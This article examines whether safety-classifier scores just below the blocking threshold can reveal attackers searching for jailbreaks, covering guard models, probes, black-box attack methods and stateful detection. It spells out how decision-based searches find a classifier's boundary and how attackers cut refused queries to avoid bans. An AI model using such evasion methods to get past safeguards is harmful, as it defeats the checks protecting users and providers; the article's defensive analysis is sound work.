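# Near-threshold classifier scores as an early warning of attackers searching for a way past an AI system's safeguards

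## What is a sub-threshold score, and why might it give early warning?

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run a smaller program, called a safety classifier, alongside the model. It examines what a user sends, and often what the model writes back, and estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. When the estimate is high enough, the system withholds the answer or hands the request to a less capable model. Some people keep changing their request until it gets through, and a technique that gets through is called a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot inspect the classifier, so they have to find jailbreaks by trial and error. The provider's classifier produces an estimate for every attempt, including those it lets through. It is an open question whether the provider can use these estimates to detect an attack before it succeeds.

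### From a score to a decision

The estimate is a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The system blocks any input that scores at or above a threshold and allows everything else. A sub-threshold score is any score below the threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the system's decision changes from allow to block.

The running example is an invented classifier that blocks any request scoring 0.80 or higher. Its near-threshold band runs from 0.60 up to 0.80, so a request that scores 0.72 goes through but is fairly close to being blocked. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

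Real systems arrive at a score in more than one way. A guard model is a language model whose developers have trained it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" when shown a piece of text. Before it answers, it gives each possible next word a raw number, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two label words and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

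score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

With logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the score is about 0.73, inside the example's near-threshold band.

A probe needs less compute because it reuses the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) multiply the activations by learned weights, add the results and a constant to get a total z, and convert z to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). One odd token could raise this score for no good reason, so they average over 16 neighbouring tokens in training and keep a running average in use. A long answer therefore has a series of scores. The system stops the answer when a score first crosses the threshold, so the highest score reached is a sensible single score for the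 exchange. The example uses this highest score for each request.

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve datasets and found that a score of 0.70 could not be read as a 70% chance of harm. They measured the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right, and counted any gap above 10 percentage points as poor. The best model for user prompts had a gap of 14.4 points, and the best for model responses had a gap of 11.4. Several models made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, so their scores cluster near 0 and 1. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard still sorted harmful from harmless well, but its gap grew to 34.9 points.

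A near-threshold band is a range of scores on one particular classifier, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. If the classifier is overconfident, the band may also be nearly empty. Few honest users would then fall into it, but the score of an attacker's request might drop from 0.98 to 0.05 without landing in the band and giving early warning.

### What moving the threshold costs

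A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Suppose the invented classifier receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.80, it blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. At 0.60, it would block 97 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones, so lowering the threshold would stop seven more harmful requests but also block 80 more harmless ones.

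Those 87 requests make up the near-threshold band. A provider that can't justify blocking them can still record them, which is much of the appeal of using near-threshold scores as a warning. The difficulty is that 80 of the 87 are honest.

Published refusal rates vary widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose design and thresholds put robustness first. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with better training data and new thresholds, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The researchers set those thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while false positives stayed under fixed limits. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat,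 a public collection of chatbot logs.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. They justify these weights by the rarity of real attacks.

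The threshold marks the point where a provider has decided that blocking is worth the annoyance to users, which may be far from the point where harm begins. Anthropic has deliberately set its threshold on the cautious side. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic can adjust the size of this margin, and made it larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models.

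A provider can also move the boundary by retraining the classifier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Retraining changes the scores themselves, so a request that scored 0.70 in July might score 0.30 in August, and a warning system tuned to the old band would need retuning.

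### Deployed systems also score what they allow

An early warning from allowed traffic is only possible if somebody computes scores for it. The large providers that have published their designs do.

Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's second-generation system; "constitutional" refers to the written rules that the developers use to generate its training examples. In the first of its two stages, a probe on the model's activations screens every exchange. If the probe's score passes a first, low threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a small language model that examines the question and answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this step to calling a manager. Users don't notice the step, so the first stage can often send harmless exchanges to the second without disrupting them.

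For the final score, Cunningham and colleagues add 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe alone would score an exchange at 0.90 and the classifier alone would score it at 0.50, the combined score is about 0.77. That is below the invented threshold of 0.80, so the exchange would go through, but its near-threshold score could be logged.

The system ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, then, roughly 5,450 looked suspicious enough for a second examination but still counted as allowed. Most of these probably ended with low final scores, because the first threshold is deliberately set low, so escalation is a much looser sign than a near-threshold score.

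Google's arrangement uses mid-range scores more directly. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that examine prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for signs of cyberattack, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. In the two-stage version, the system relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to a full language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The uncertain range can extend to both sides of the probe's own threshold, unlike the near-threshold band in the running example. Google uses a mid-range score to make a better decision about one prompt, whereas an early warning would use such scores to learn about the person who keeps sending the prompts.

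### Defences with and without a memory

Both designs are stateless, meaning that they judge each exchange on its own. They may take in a long conversation, but nothing carries over to the next one. Attackers can therefore keep trying with almost no penalty for failure, since the hundredth attempt meets the same classifier as the first. *MalProtect* (2023) measured this weakness in malware detectors, which sort harmful programs from harmless ones. Against stateless detectors, attackers who could only send queries and observe the verdict evaded detection more than 70% of the time on average, and every time in some settings.

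A stateful defence also uses earlier queries when it judges a new one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the idea for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They observed that an attacker without inside knowledge has to search by sending many queries, using each answer to choose the next, until the classifier allows a forbidden input. Their central hypothesis was that the sequence of queries in such a search differs recognisably from ordinary use. If so, a defender can detect the search while it is still going on, without having to recognise the final, successful input, which had proved very hard. Their defence stored each account's recent images and raised an alarm when a new image was too close to several old ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based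 Black-Box Attacks* that a detector that reacts to weaker resemblance catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more honest users.

Chen and colleagues looked at how similar the queries were. The proposal to watch near-threshold scores applies their hypothesis to the scores instead. It holds that an attacker's failed and partial attempts leave a pattern in the scores before the first success, and that honest use seldom produces the same pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), also on image classifiers, gives a plausible reason to expect such a pattern. Each query in a search depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores depend on one another too. Lee and colleagues expect no such dependence in the scores of surveillance video frames, even though the frames may be as similar as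 an attacker's queries. The provider also has better information than the attacker, because it can see every score even when the user sees only a refusal.

Sub-threshold scores may fail to give early warning for two reasons. First, an attacker can prepare an attack offline against a substitute model and send only the finished version, which Chen and colleagues concede no monitoring of queries can catch. Second, Lee and colleagues observe that an attacker who manages to submit queries near the decision boundary is probably close to success already, so the alarm may leave little time to respond.

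Providers have begun to keep the records that a stateful defence needs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would retain all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to defend against attacks that operate across many requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had added new privacy safeguards for business users. Retention makes it possible to look for patterns in scores, but it is not evidence that Anthropic does so.

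Anthropic's research already uses a very simple signal of this kind. To count attack attempts in a paid testing programme, Cunningham and colleagues included only users for whom the classifier had refused more than 5% of queries, because they assumed the rest were using their access for something else. That cut-off is a hundred times the refusal rate in ordinary traffic. They applied it to people they had invited to attack the system, so it is weak evidence of how well the same rule would pick out attackers among the public. The rule also relies on refusals, which lie above the threshold.

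### A search usually starts above the threshold

A plainly harmful request scores high, so the attacker has to bring the score down. In the running example, a search might produce the scores 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.78. The classifier refuses the first four requests and allows the fifth. If the fifth answer contains what the attacker wanted, the attack has already succeeded by the first sub-threshold score, and an alarm that covers only scores from 0.60 to 0.80 could not have gone off in time. The falling scores of the four refused requests gave earlier warning, but they were all above the threshold.

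Near-threshold scores can come before success when getting past the classifier is not enough. The model may still decline to answer. The attacker may also have reworded the request so much that the answer is less useful. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the most successful-looking reports from their testers had reworded a harmful question until it seemed innocuous, and they judged many of the resulting answers far less useful than the grading suggested. Anthropic describes minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 that got past the classifier only for requests in the safety margin, which were very unlikely to do harm. Some attackers also need more than one answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got detailed enough answers to more than five of their eight test questions, so a tester could get several answers past the classifier and still be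 some way from the goal.

An attacker may also start with a harmless request and add to it step by step. The scores then rise through the band from below, and the other allowed replies come before the one that gives the attacker what they wanted. How much warning the band can give depends on which of these routes attackers take. It also depends on counting an allowed request as a success only if the reply gives the attacker what they wanted.

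## How does an attacker search a classifier, and what scores does the search leave behind?

Most of what researchers know about these searches comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "tiger cat" and "bus". The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an adversarial example, a nearly identical copy that gets another label. If we treat the correct label as forbidden, the classifier works like a safeguard that blocks a picture until its label changes. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) counts flagged queries in this way.

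The comparison is imperfect because an image classifier usually scores every class and picks the highest, so its decision boundary lies where two classes tie rather than at a fixed score such as 0.80. An attacker can also change a picture almost smoothly, by slightly adjusting each of the about 150,000 numbers that make up a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Text changes by at least a character at a time, and one word can change the score a lot. The traces described below are therefore probably less noisy for images than they would be for text.

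### When the attacker can see the scores

In a score-based attack, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even while the classifier keeps blocking the picture. The most useful information is the gradient, g, which lists how fast the score rises as each number in the picture increases. Only someone with access to the classifier's internals can compute g directly, but an outsider can estimate it from pairs of queries.

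Let s(x) be the score of picture x, u a random direction (a small change to every pixel at once) and σ the size of the step. For a small step, the score changes by the slope along u, written g · u, plus a smaller term for the curvature c:

s(x + σu) ≈ s(x) + σ(g · u) + ½σ²c

s(x − σu) ≈ s(x) − σ(g · u) + ½σ²c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both s(x) and the curvature, which leaves

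[s(x + σu) − s(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ g · u

If the two scores are 0.93 and 0.91 and σ is 0.01, the slope along u is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, so the attacker knows that moving against u lowers the score.

One slope says little about 150,000 numbers, so the attacker repeats the measurement in n random directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and takes the average:

g ≈ (1/n) × the sum of (slope along uᵢ) × uᵢ

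When a direction leads downhill, its slope is negative, so multiplying the direction by its slope reverses it. Every term therefore points at least slightly uphill. The sideways parts are random and tend to cancel. An estimate takes 2n queries, and the attacker can choose n. Measuring each number separately would take about 300,000 queries for a single step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues based an attack on this estimate in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They tested it on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tried to make the classifier give each picture a randomly chosen wrong label. They could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range. The attack worked on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures and took a median of 11,550 queries.

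Random search is simpler and often takes fewer queries. The attacker makes a random change to the picture, keeps it if the score improves, and otherwise reverts it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes one square patch at a time and shrinks the patches as the search goes on. On three ImageNet classifiers, its successful attacks took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average, while an attack that estimates gradients took 957, 727 and 394. Any wrong label counted as success, which makes the task easier than the one Ilyas and colleagues set.

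The medians were much lower, at 24, 11 and 1, because a few pictures that needed many queries raised the averages. On the third classifier, at least half of the successful attacks needed only one query, because the starting pattern of coloured stripes was enough. Monitoring scores can't give early warning of an attack that succeeds on its first query.

In longer score-based searches, the scores drift downward. An attacker who estimates gradients sends a batch of queries that get nearly equal scores, uses the results to adjust the input, and sends another batch that scores slightly lower. An attacker using random search keeps only the changes that lower the score, but the provider's log also includes the rejected changes, so the decline is less smooth.

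The scores drift while they are still above the threshold, as in the earlier example of four refusals followed by a success. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that score-based attacks typically start from the original forbidden input, so they issue only flagged queries. Square Attack stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so the only allowed query in the log would be the successful one.

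Few attackers could search a deployed safeguard this way, because users normally see only a refusal, not a score. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would reveal its confidence scores. Attackers can still search without seeing the score, and a later section discusses how much seeing it would help them.

### When the attacker sees only the decision

A decision-based attack usually starts from the other side, with a picture that the classifier already allows, such as random noise or a photo of something harmless. This picture is useless to the attacker, who moves it towards the forbidden picture while keeping it allowed. The attack succeeds if the result is close enough to the forbidden picture to serve the attacker's purpose.

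The quickest way to find the boundary between the two pictures is bisection. The attacker tests an even mixture of the two. If the classifier allows it, the boundary lies in the half nearer the forbidden picture, and if not, in the other half. The attacker then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Each query halves the range that could contain the boundary, so ten queries shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size.

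Suppose the invented classifier scores a mixture by the formula 1/(1 + e^−10(t − 0.5)), where t is the share of the forbidden picture in it. The score rises from nearly 0 at t = 0 to nearly 1 at t = 1, and crosses 0.80 just before t = 0.639. Bisection in steps of a thousandth then produces these scores:

0.50, 0.92, 0.78, 0.87, 0.83, 0.804, 0.791, 0.797, 0.801, 0.799

The attacker sees only five refusals and five acceptances, while the provider sees the scores approach the threshold from both sides.

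The mixture at the first boundary point the attacker finds usually still looks wrong, so the attacker has to move along the boundary to a point nearer the forbidden picture. In the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker takes small random steps and keeps those that bring the picture closer to it without getting blocked. The attack adjusts its step size according to how many sideways steps stay on the allowed side. If the steps are short enough, the boundary looks flat and about half should stay there. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

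This method works but wastes most of the classifier's answers. On one ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues needed an average of about 1.2 million queries per picture before the attack stopped improving, although the changes to the picture were too small to notice long before that.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also learn from the failed steps. From a point on the boundary, the attacker sends B copies of the picture, each with a tiny random change uᵢ. An allowed copy gets the value a = +1 and a blocked one a = −1. The average

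(1/B) × the sum of aᵢ × uᵢ

points roughly straight away from the forbidden side. A change that leads into allowed territory keeps its direction, a change that leads into blocked territory turns round, and the sideways parts tend to cancel. It is the same trick as in the gradient estimate, with a yes or no in place of a measured slope.

The trick depends on starting at the boundary. Further into allowed territory, every copy gets +1, so the sum is only an average of random directions. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected direction becomes exact as the changes shrink, but only for a starting point on the boundary. Their attack therefore returns to the boundary in every round. The attacker estimates the direction, steps that way into allowed territory, and then uses bisection to reach a boundary point closer to the forbidden picture.

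When any wrong label counted as success, HopSkipJump reduced the median change to a picture to 9.75 after 1,000 queries to an ImageNet classifier, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The change is measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The Boundary Attack's median was 31.95 after 5,000 queries under the same conditions. When HopSkipJump had to produce a particular label, its median was 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

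Ilyas and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that saw only labels. It took a median of 2.7 million queries, compared with 11,550 for the version that saw scores. That ratio of more than 200 overstates how much scores help an attacker, because later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, and query counts are still falling. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, choose a better starting direction from the image itself, without using any queries, and aim for attacks that need fewer than 100. But Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call the number of queries a major obstacle to using such attacks in practice. A defender hoping to see a pattern before the attack succeeds has far more data to work with if the search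 takes several thousand queries than if it takes 50.

### Why efficient queries gather at the boundary

A yes-or-no answer is worth most when the attacker can't predict it. Let p be the probability, judged by what the attacker knows before sending a query, that the classifier will block it. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, the answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

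bits of information. At p = 0.5, H is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, and at p = 0.01 only about 0.08, so an attacker would need at least twelve such queries to learn as much as from one even bet. The formula is symmetrical, and a query that the classifier will almost certainly block is as uninformative as one that it will almost certainly allow.

An attacker needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information to find the boundary among 1,000 equally likely positions. Each yes-or-no query gives at most one bit, so the search takes at least ten queries. Bisection achieves this minimum because the two answers are equally likely at every midpoint.

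The probability p describes the attacker's uncertainty, not the classifier's score. At the start, the attacker has little idea where the boundary is, so the even bet may be far from it, as with the first query in the example, which scored 0.50. As the attacker learns more, the answers become predictable everywhere except close to the boundary, so any efficient search must end up close to the boundary.

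Some classifiers give varying answers to the same input, for example because the defender adds random noise. H(p) is then an upper limit on what the attacker learns from an answer, since part of the surprise is noise. The attacker learns the mutual information, which is H(p) minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the attacker knew exactly where the boundary was. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) use this quantity to choose each query. They assume that the probability of a block rises along the line between the two pictures in an S-shaped curve with unknown position, steepness and noise. They then send the query whose answer should reveal most about those three unknowns.

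Without noise, PopSkipJump's procedure becomes ordinary bisection. In a test on pictures of handwritten digits, randomly changing 5% of the classifier's answers made the median change HopSkipJump needed to make to a picture almost four times as large, while PopSkipJump's stayed the same. This supports the view that successful decision-based searches choose queries whose answers are most informative.

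The direction estimates work the same way and make up most of the queries. On an ImageNet classifier, Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump spent 93% of its queries testing small changes around a boundary point and only 7% measuring distances. The classifier flagged 55% of the small changes, close to the even split that would give the attacker one bit of information per query.

A decision-based search thus leaves scores concentrated around the threshold, while a score-based search leaves a long drift towards it. Lee and colleagues expect the scores to depend on one another over time in both cases, but the level of the scores differs. A provider that hides its scores should look for a cluster, and one that reveals them should look for a decline.

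How tightly the scores cluster depends on the classifier, because a small change to an input near the boundary may still move the score a long way. If the score in the example rose ten times as steeply, three of the ten bisection queries would score between 0.60 and 0.80, instead of four. The later queries still fall in that band on a steep classifier, but only because the attacker can divide the distance between two pictures into very small steps, which isn't possible with text.

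Changes to an image also have a minimum size, because real services accept brightness levels only as whole numbers from 0 to 255. These steps are much coarser than the ones in most experiments. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is why they found a commercial detector of sexual images much harder to evade than their laboratory classifiers.

### Which side of the threshold the trace falls on

The near-threshold band covers only allowed queries, so it matters how a search's queries divide between allowed and blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five decision-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier until the median change to the picture reached a set size. Opt and Sign-Opt measure the distance to the boundary in many directions. RayS, which needed the fewest queries, flips the changes in whole blocks of pixels. Its target limited the largest change to any one pixel value, not the total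 change, so its query counts aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries (median) | Total queries (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-Opt | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Opt | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

An attacker using HopSkipJump would therefore leave about 800 allowed queries, most of them close to the boundary, but also more than 950 refusals. A provider that counted refusals would notice this attacker without looking at any scores below the threshold.

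Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers have been counting the wrong thing. A harmless upload costs the attacker almost nothing, while a flagged one may bring a suspension or a ban. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged)

where c₀ is the small cost of sending any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in 2023, they estimated that a flagged query costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in one album. The estimate assumes that the main expense is opening new accounts, and it says nothing about AI providers, whose rules may be stricter or looser.

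Bisection is a poor choice when refusals harm the attacker much more than allowed queries do, because about half of its queries are refused. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with plenty of eggs would use bisection, but someone with only one has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks. An attacker can likewise start from the allowed picture and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, so that the first refusal marks the boundary. An attacker who can risk two refusals can take large steps until the first, then return to the last allowed picture and continue in small steps until the second.

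In a bisection, the attacker learns one bit per query and half the queries are flagged, so the search yields about 2 bits per flagged query. A step-by-step search through a thousand positions yields the full 10 bits for one flag, but it takes hundreds of queries with nearly predictable results. The first step has only a one in a thousand chance of crossing the boundary, so its result provides about 0.01 bits.

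Debenedetti and colleagues replaced bisection with these searches, made some further adjustments, and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, they cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 while making 2.1 to 3.4 times as many allowed ones. Opt had the largest reduction, a factor of 7.3, but made about 350 times as many allowed queries. Their version of HopSkipJump drew the fewest flags of any attack that limits the total change, but this was only a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 fewer than the original drew, and it needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. They acknowledge that attacks needing this many extra queries are probably impractical.

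Their most realistic test was on the commercial detector of sexual images. The original RayS needed 225 queries to bring the change to the image within the chosen limit, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The modified version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, so the number of allowed queries rose from 53 to 232. At seven violations per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. That reduction is calculated, because the service didn't punish flagged queries, but the shift from flagged to allowed queries was measured on a deployed classifier whose workings the researchers could not see.

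### Avoiding refusals puts more evidence in allowed traffic

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the earlier work gives almost no weight to the number of allowed queries. By their count, the modified HopSkipJump sends about a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. On a platform that bans an account after ten violations and limits it to 2,400 posts a day, the attacker would lose ten accounts to bans but need about 400 to send the allowed queries in one day.

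An attacker who wants to avoid flagged queries can replace bisection with an uneven split. If a flagged query counts c times as much as an allowed one, the attacker splits the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, with the shorter part on the allowed side. This is bisection when c = 1, and it approaches a step-by-step search as c grows. When a flagged query counted a thousand times as much, the weighted query total for bisection was about 2.5 times that for the uneven split.

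The table shows how these choices affect the invented classifier's scores. Each search finds the same boundary to within a thousandth of the distance, and the scores come from the formula above. The uneven split assumes that a flagged query is ten times as bad for the attacker as an allowed one.

| Way of finding the boundary | Total queries | Blocked (0.80 or higher) | Allowed, in the band (0.60 up to 0.80) | Allowed, below 0.60 |
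|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Uneven split | 20 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Large steps, then small | 51 | 2 | 33 | 16 |
| Small steps only | 639 | 1 | 98 | 540 |

As the attacker cuts refusals from five to one, the number of near-threshold queries rises from 4 to 98. But most of the extra queries in the last row score below the band, so the band's share of allowed queries falls from 80% to about 15%. On the classifier whose score is ten times steeper, the step-by-step search would leave only 9 of its 513 allowed queries in the band. The table suggests that whether a provider can pick out the attacker by counting near-threshold queries depends on whether it looks at their number or their share, which the next section examines.

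In most searches, the attacker spends only a small part of the effort finding the boundary and a larger part estimating its direction. Debenedetti and colleagues saw little room to improve that estimation, because to get fewer refusals from random changes, the attacker would already have to know the boundary's shape, which the queries are meant to reveal. They measured distances instead, which explains the huge overhead.

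Salmani and colleagues reduce the number of blocked queries by moving the centre of the random changes slightly into the region the classifier allows, and they give each block more weight in the average. A query with a 10% chance of being blocked gives the attacker only 0.47 bits of information on average, but that comes to 4.7 bits per blocked query, compared with 2 bits at a 50% chance. At a 1% chance, it is about 8 bits per blocked query.

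In that analysis, the best shift of the centre, measured directly away from the boundary, is never larger than the random changes themselves. Any further away, no change could reach the boundary, and the attacker would learn nothing from the answers. So an attacker who tries to limit refusals still stays close to the boundary, but mostly on the allowed side. Sub-threshold scores should be most useful to a defender against this kind of search.

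Salmani and colleagues tested their changes in four existing attacks on several image classifiers. The gains were small when a flagged query counted two or five times as much as an allowed one. At ratios of 100 and 1,000, the new way of estimating directions made the change to the image about 40% smaller for the same weighted total of queries. Their versions also beat the modified HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues when only flagged queries counted. The method relies on the boundary being nearly flat at close range, which is a common assumption for images. Salmani and colleagues expect the method to be hard to adapt to language models because text prompts come in discrete pieces.

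Both papers penalise the attacker for refused queries and for the total number of queries, but not for scores close to the threshold. Debenedetti and colleagues say they did not consider defences that examine sequences of queries. If a provider monitored scores near the threshold, an allowed query just below it would carry a risk of detection. An attacker who knew this would have to weigh that risk against the information that only such queries provide.

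*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated search that used only block-or-allow decisions to get past two classifiers deployed to protect language models. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The testers used accounts exempt from bans, and UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account.

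## Can counting near-threshold queries reveal an attack?

If an attacker who sees only decisions has to work close to the decision boundary, a provider may be able to detect them by counting the queries that land there. The idea comes from digital watermarking. A watermark is a faint pattern that a copyright owner adds to an image, film or recording, and a detector in a player or on a website checks for it. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can submit altered copies until the detector no longer finds it. Watermark researchers call this an oracle attack. It is a decision-based attack in which the detector's decision is whether a copy is watermarked, rather than whether a query should be blocked.

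### A second detector above the first

Early defences tried to make the boundary harder to find, for example by giving random answers close to it. In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2017), Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues object that an attacker can average out the randomness, and that random answers don't alert the defender to an attack. In *Are you threatening me?* (2014), Barni, Comesana Alfaro and colleagues had proposed leaving the detector unchanged and adding a second one solely to decide whether the first is under attack.

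A simple watermark shows why this could work. The owner describes an image by L numbers and adds either +γ or −γ to each, following a secret pattern w. The detector multiplies each number in a query y by the matching number in w and adds up the products:

c = y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + y_L w_L

In an unmarked image the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so c is near 0. The watermark adds γ² to c for each of the L numbers, or Lγ² in total. Tondi and colleagues put the boundary halfway, at Lγ²/2, in their experiments on photographs.

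Suppose L is 10,000, γ is 3 and the image's own numbers have a standard deviation of 50. Then c averages 0 for unmarked images and 90,000 for marked ones, both with a standard deviation of 15,000. The boundary, at 45,000, is three standard deviations from each average. If c follows a bell curve, only about 0.34% of honest queries come within 5,000 of the boundary. An attacker who bisects between a typical marked image and a typical unmarked one stays within that range after four halvings.

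The closeness-to-the-boundary test counts the queries in a margin like this one to decide whether a batch of N queries came from honest users or from an attack. The defender sets the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm and, within that limit, tries to miss as few attacks as possible. The test's only assumption about the attacker is that a successful search needs many queries close to the boundary.

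The same test is easy to set up for the invented classifier, where 0.8% of honest requests score from 0.60 up to 0.80. Suppose the provider looks at ten requests at a time and accepts a false alarm in at most one honest batch in 10,000. If each honest request falls in the band independently with probability q, the probability of finding k of them there is

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

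With N = 10 and q = 0.008, an honest batch has two or more requests in the band about 0.28% of the time, which is too often. It has three or more only 0.006% of the time, so the provider can set the alarm at three. The ten-query bisection described earlier put four queries in the band. The third of these was the eighth query overall, so the alarm would go off before the search finished.

Unlike the watermark margin, which covers both sides of the boundary, the near-threshold band covers only allowed requests. Extending the band up to 0.90, to include refusals that score just above the threshold, would raise the number of bisection queries in it from four of the ten to eight. The share of honest requests that fall in the band would rise only from 0.8% to at most 1%, because the classifier blocks just 20 honest requests in 10,000.

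### When honest queries share the batch

The 2014 analysis assumed that a batch was either entirely honest or entirely malicious. In *The Effectiveness of the Meta-Detection for Countering Oracle Attacks in Watermarking*, Tondi, Comesana-Alfaro and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption and let honest queries mix with the attacker's. The same mathematics applies whether the attacker sends innocuous queries as cover or shares the detector with honest users.

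Mixing the attacker's queries with honest requests makes the test much weaker. Suppose the provider with the invented classifier looks at 100 requests at a time, ten from the bisection and 90 honest ones. To stay under one false alarm in 10,000, it must raise the alarm level from three near-threshold queries to seven. The bisection still supplies only four, so at least three honest requests would also have to fall in the band. That happens about 4% of the time, whereas the alarm was certain in a batch of ten.

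Suppose a batch of N queries includes m attack queries, and that a share a of attack queries and a share q of honest queries fall in the band. The attack queries raise the expected count in the band by m(a − q), while the chance variation in an all-honest batch's count is about √(Nq(1 − q)). An attacker can therefore send twice as many queries in a batch four times as large without becoming easier to detect.

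This makes the batch size hard to choose. Tondi and colleagues note that an attack may succeed before the defender has finished counting a very large batch, but that with very small batches the attacker can spread the search so thinly that none contains more than a few useful queries. Doing so takes time, though, and they consider the delay a real drawback for an attacker who has to work on a film or broadcast as it plays.

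They also report that the 2015 analysis guarantees detection only when the number of attack queries grows at least as fast as the logarithm of L as images get more detailed. This condition applies in the limit of very large images, so a defender can't use it to work out how many queries a particular search can make before the alarm goes off.

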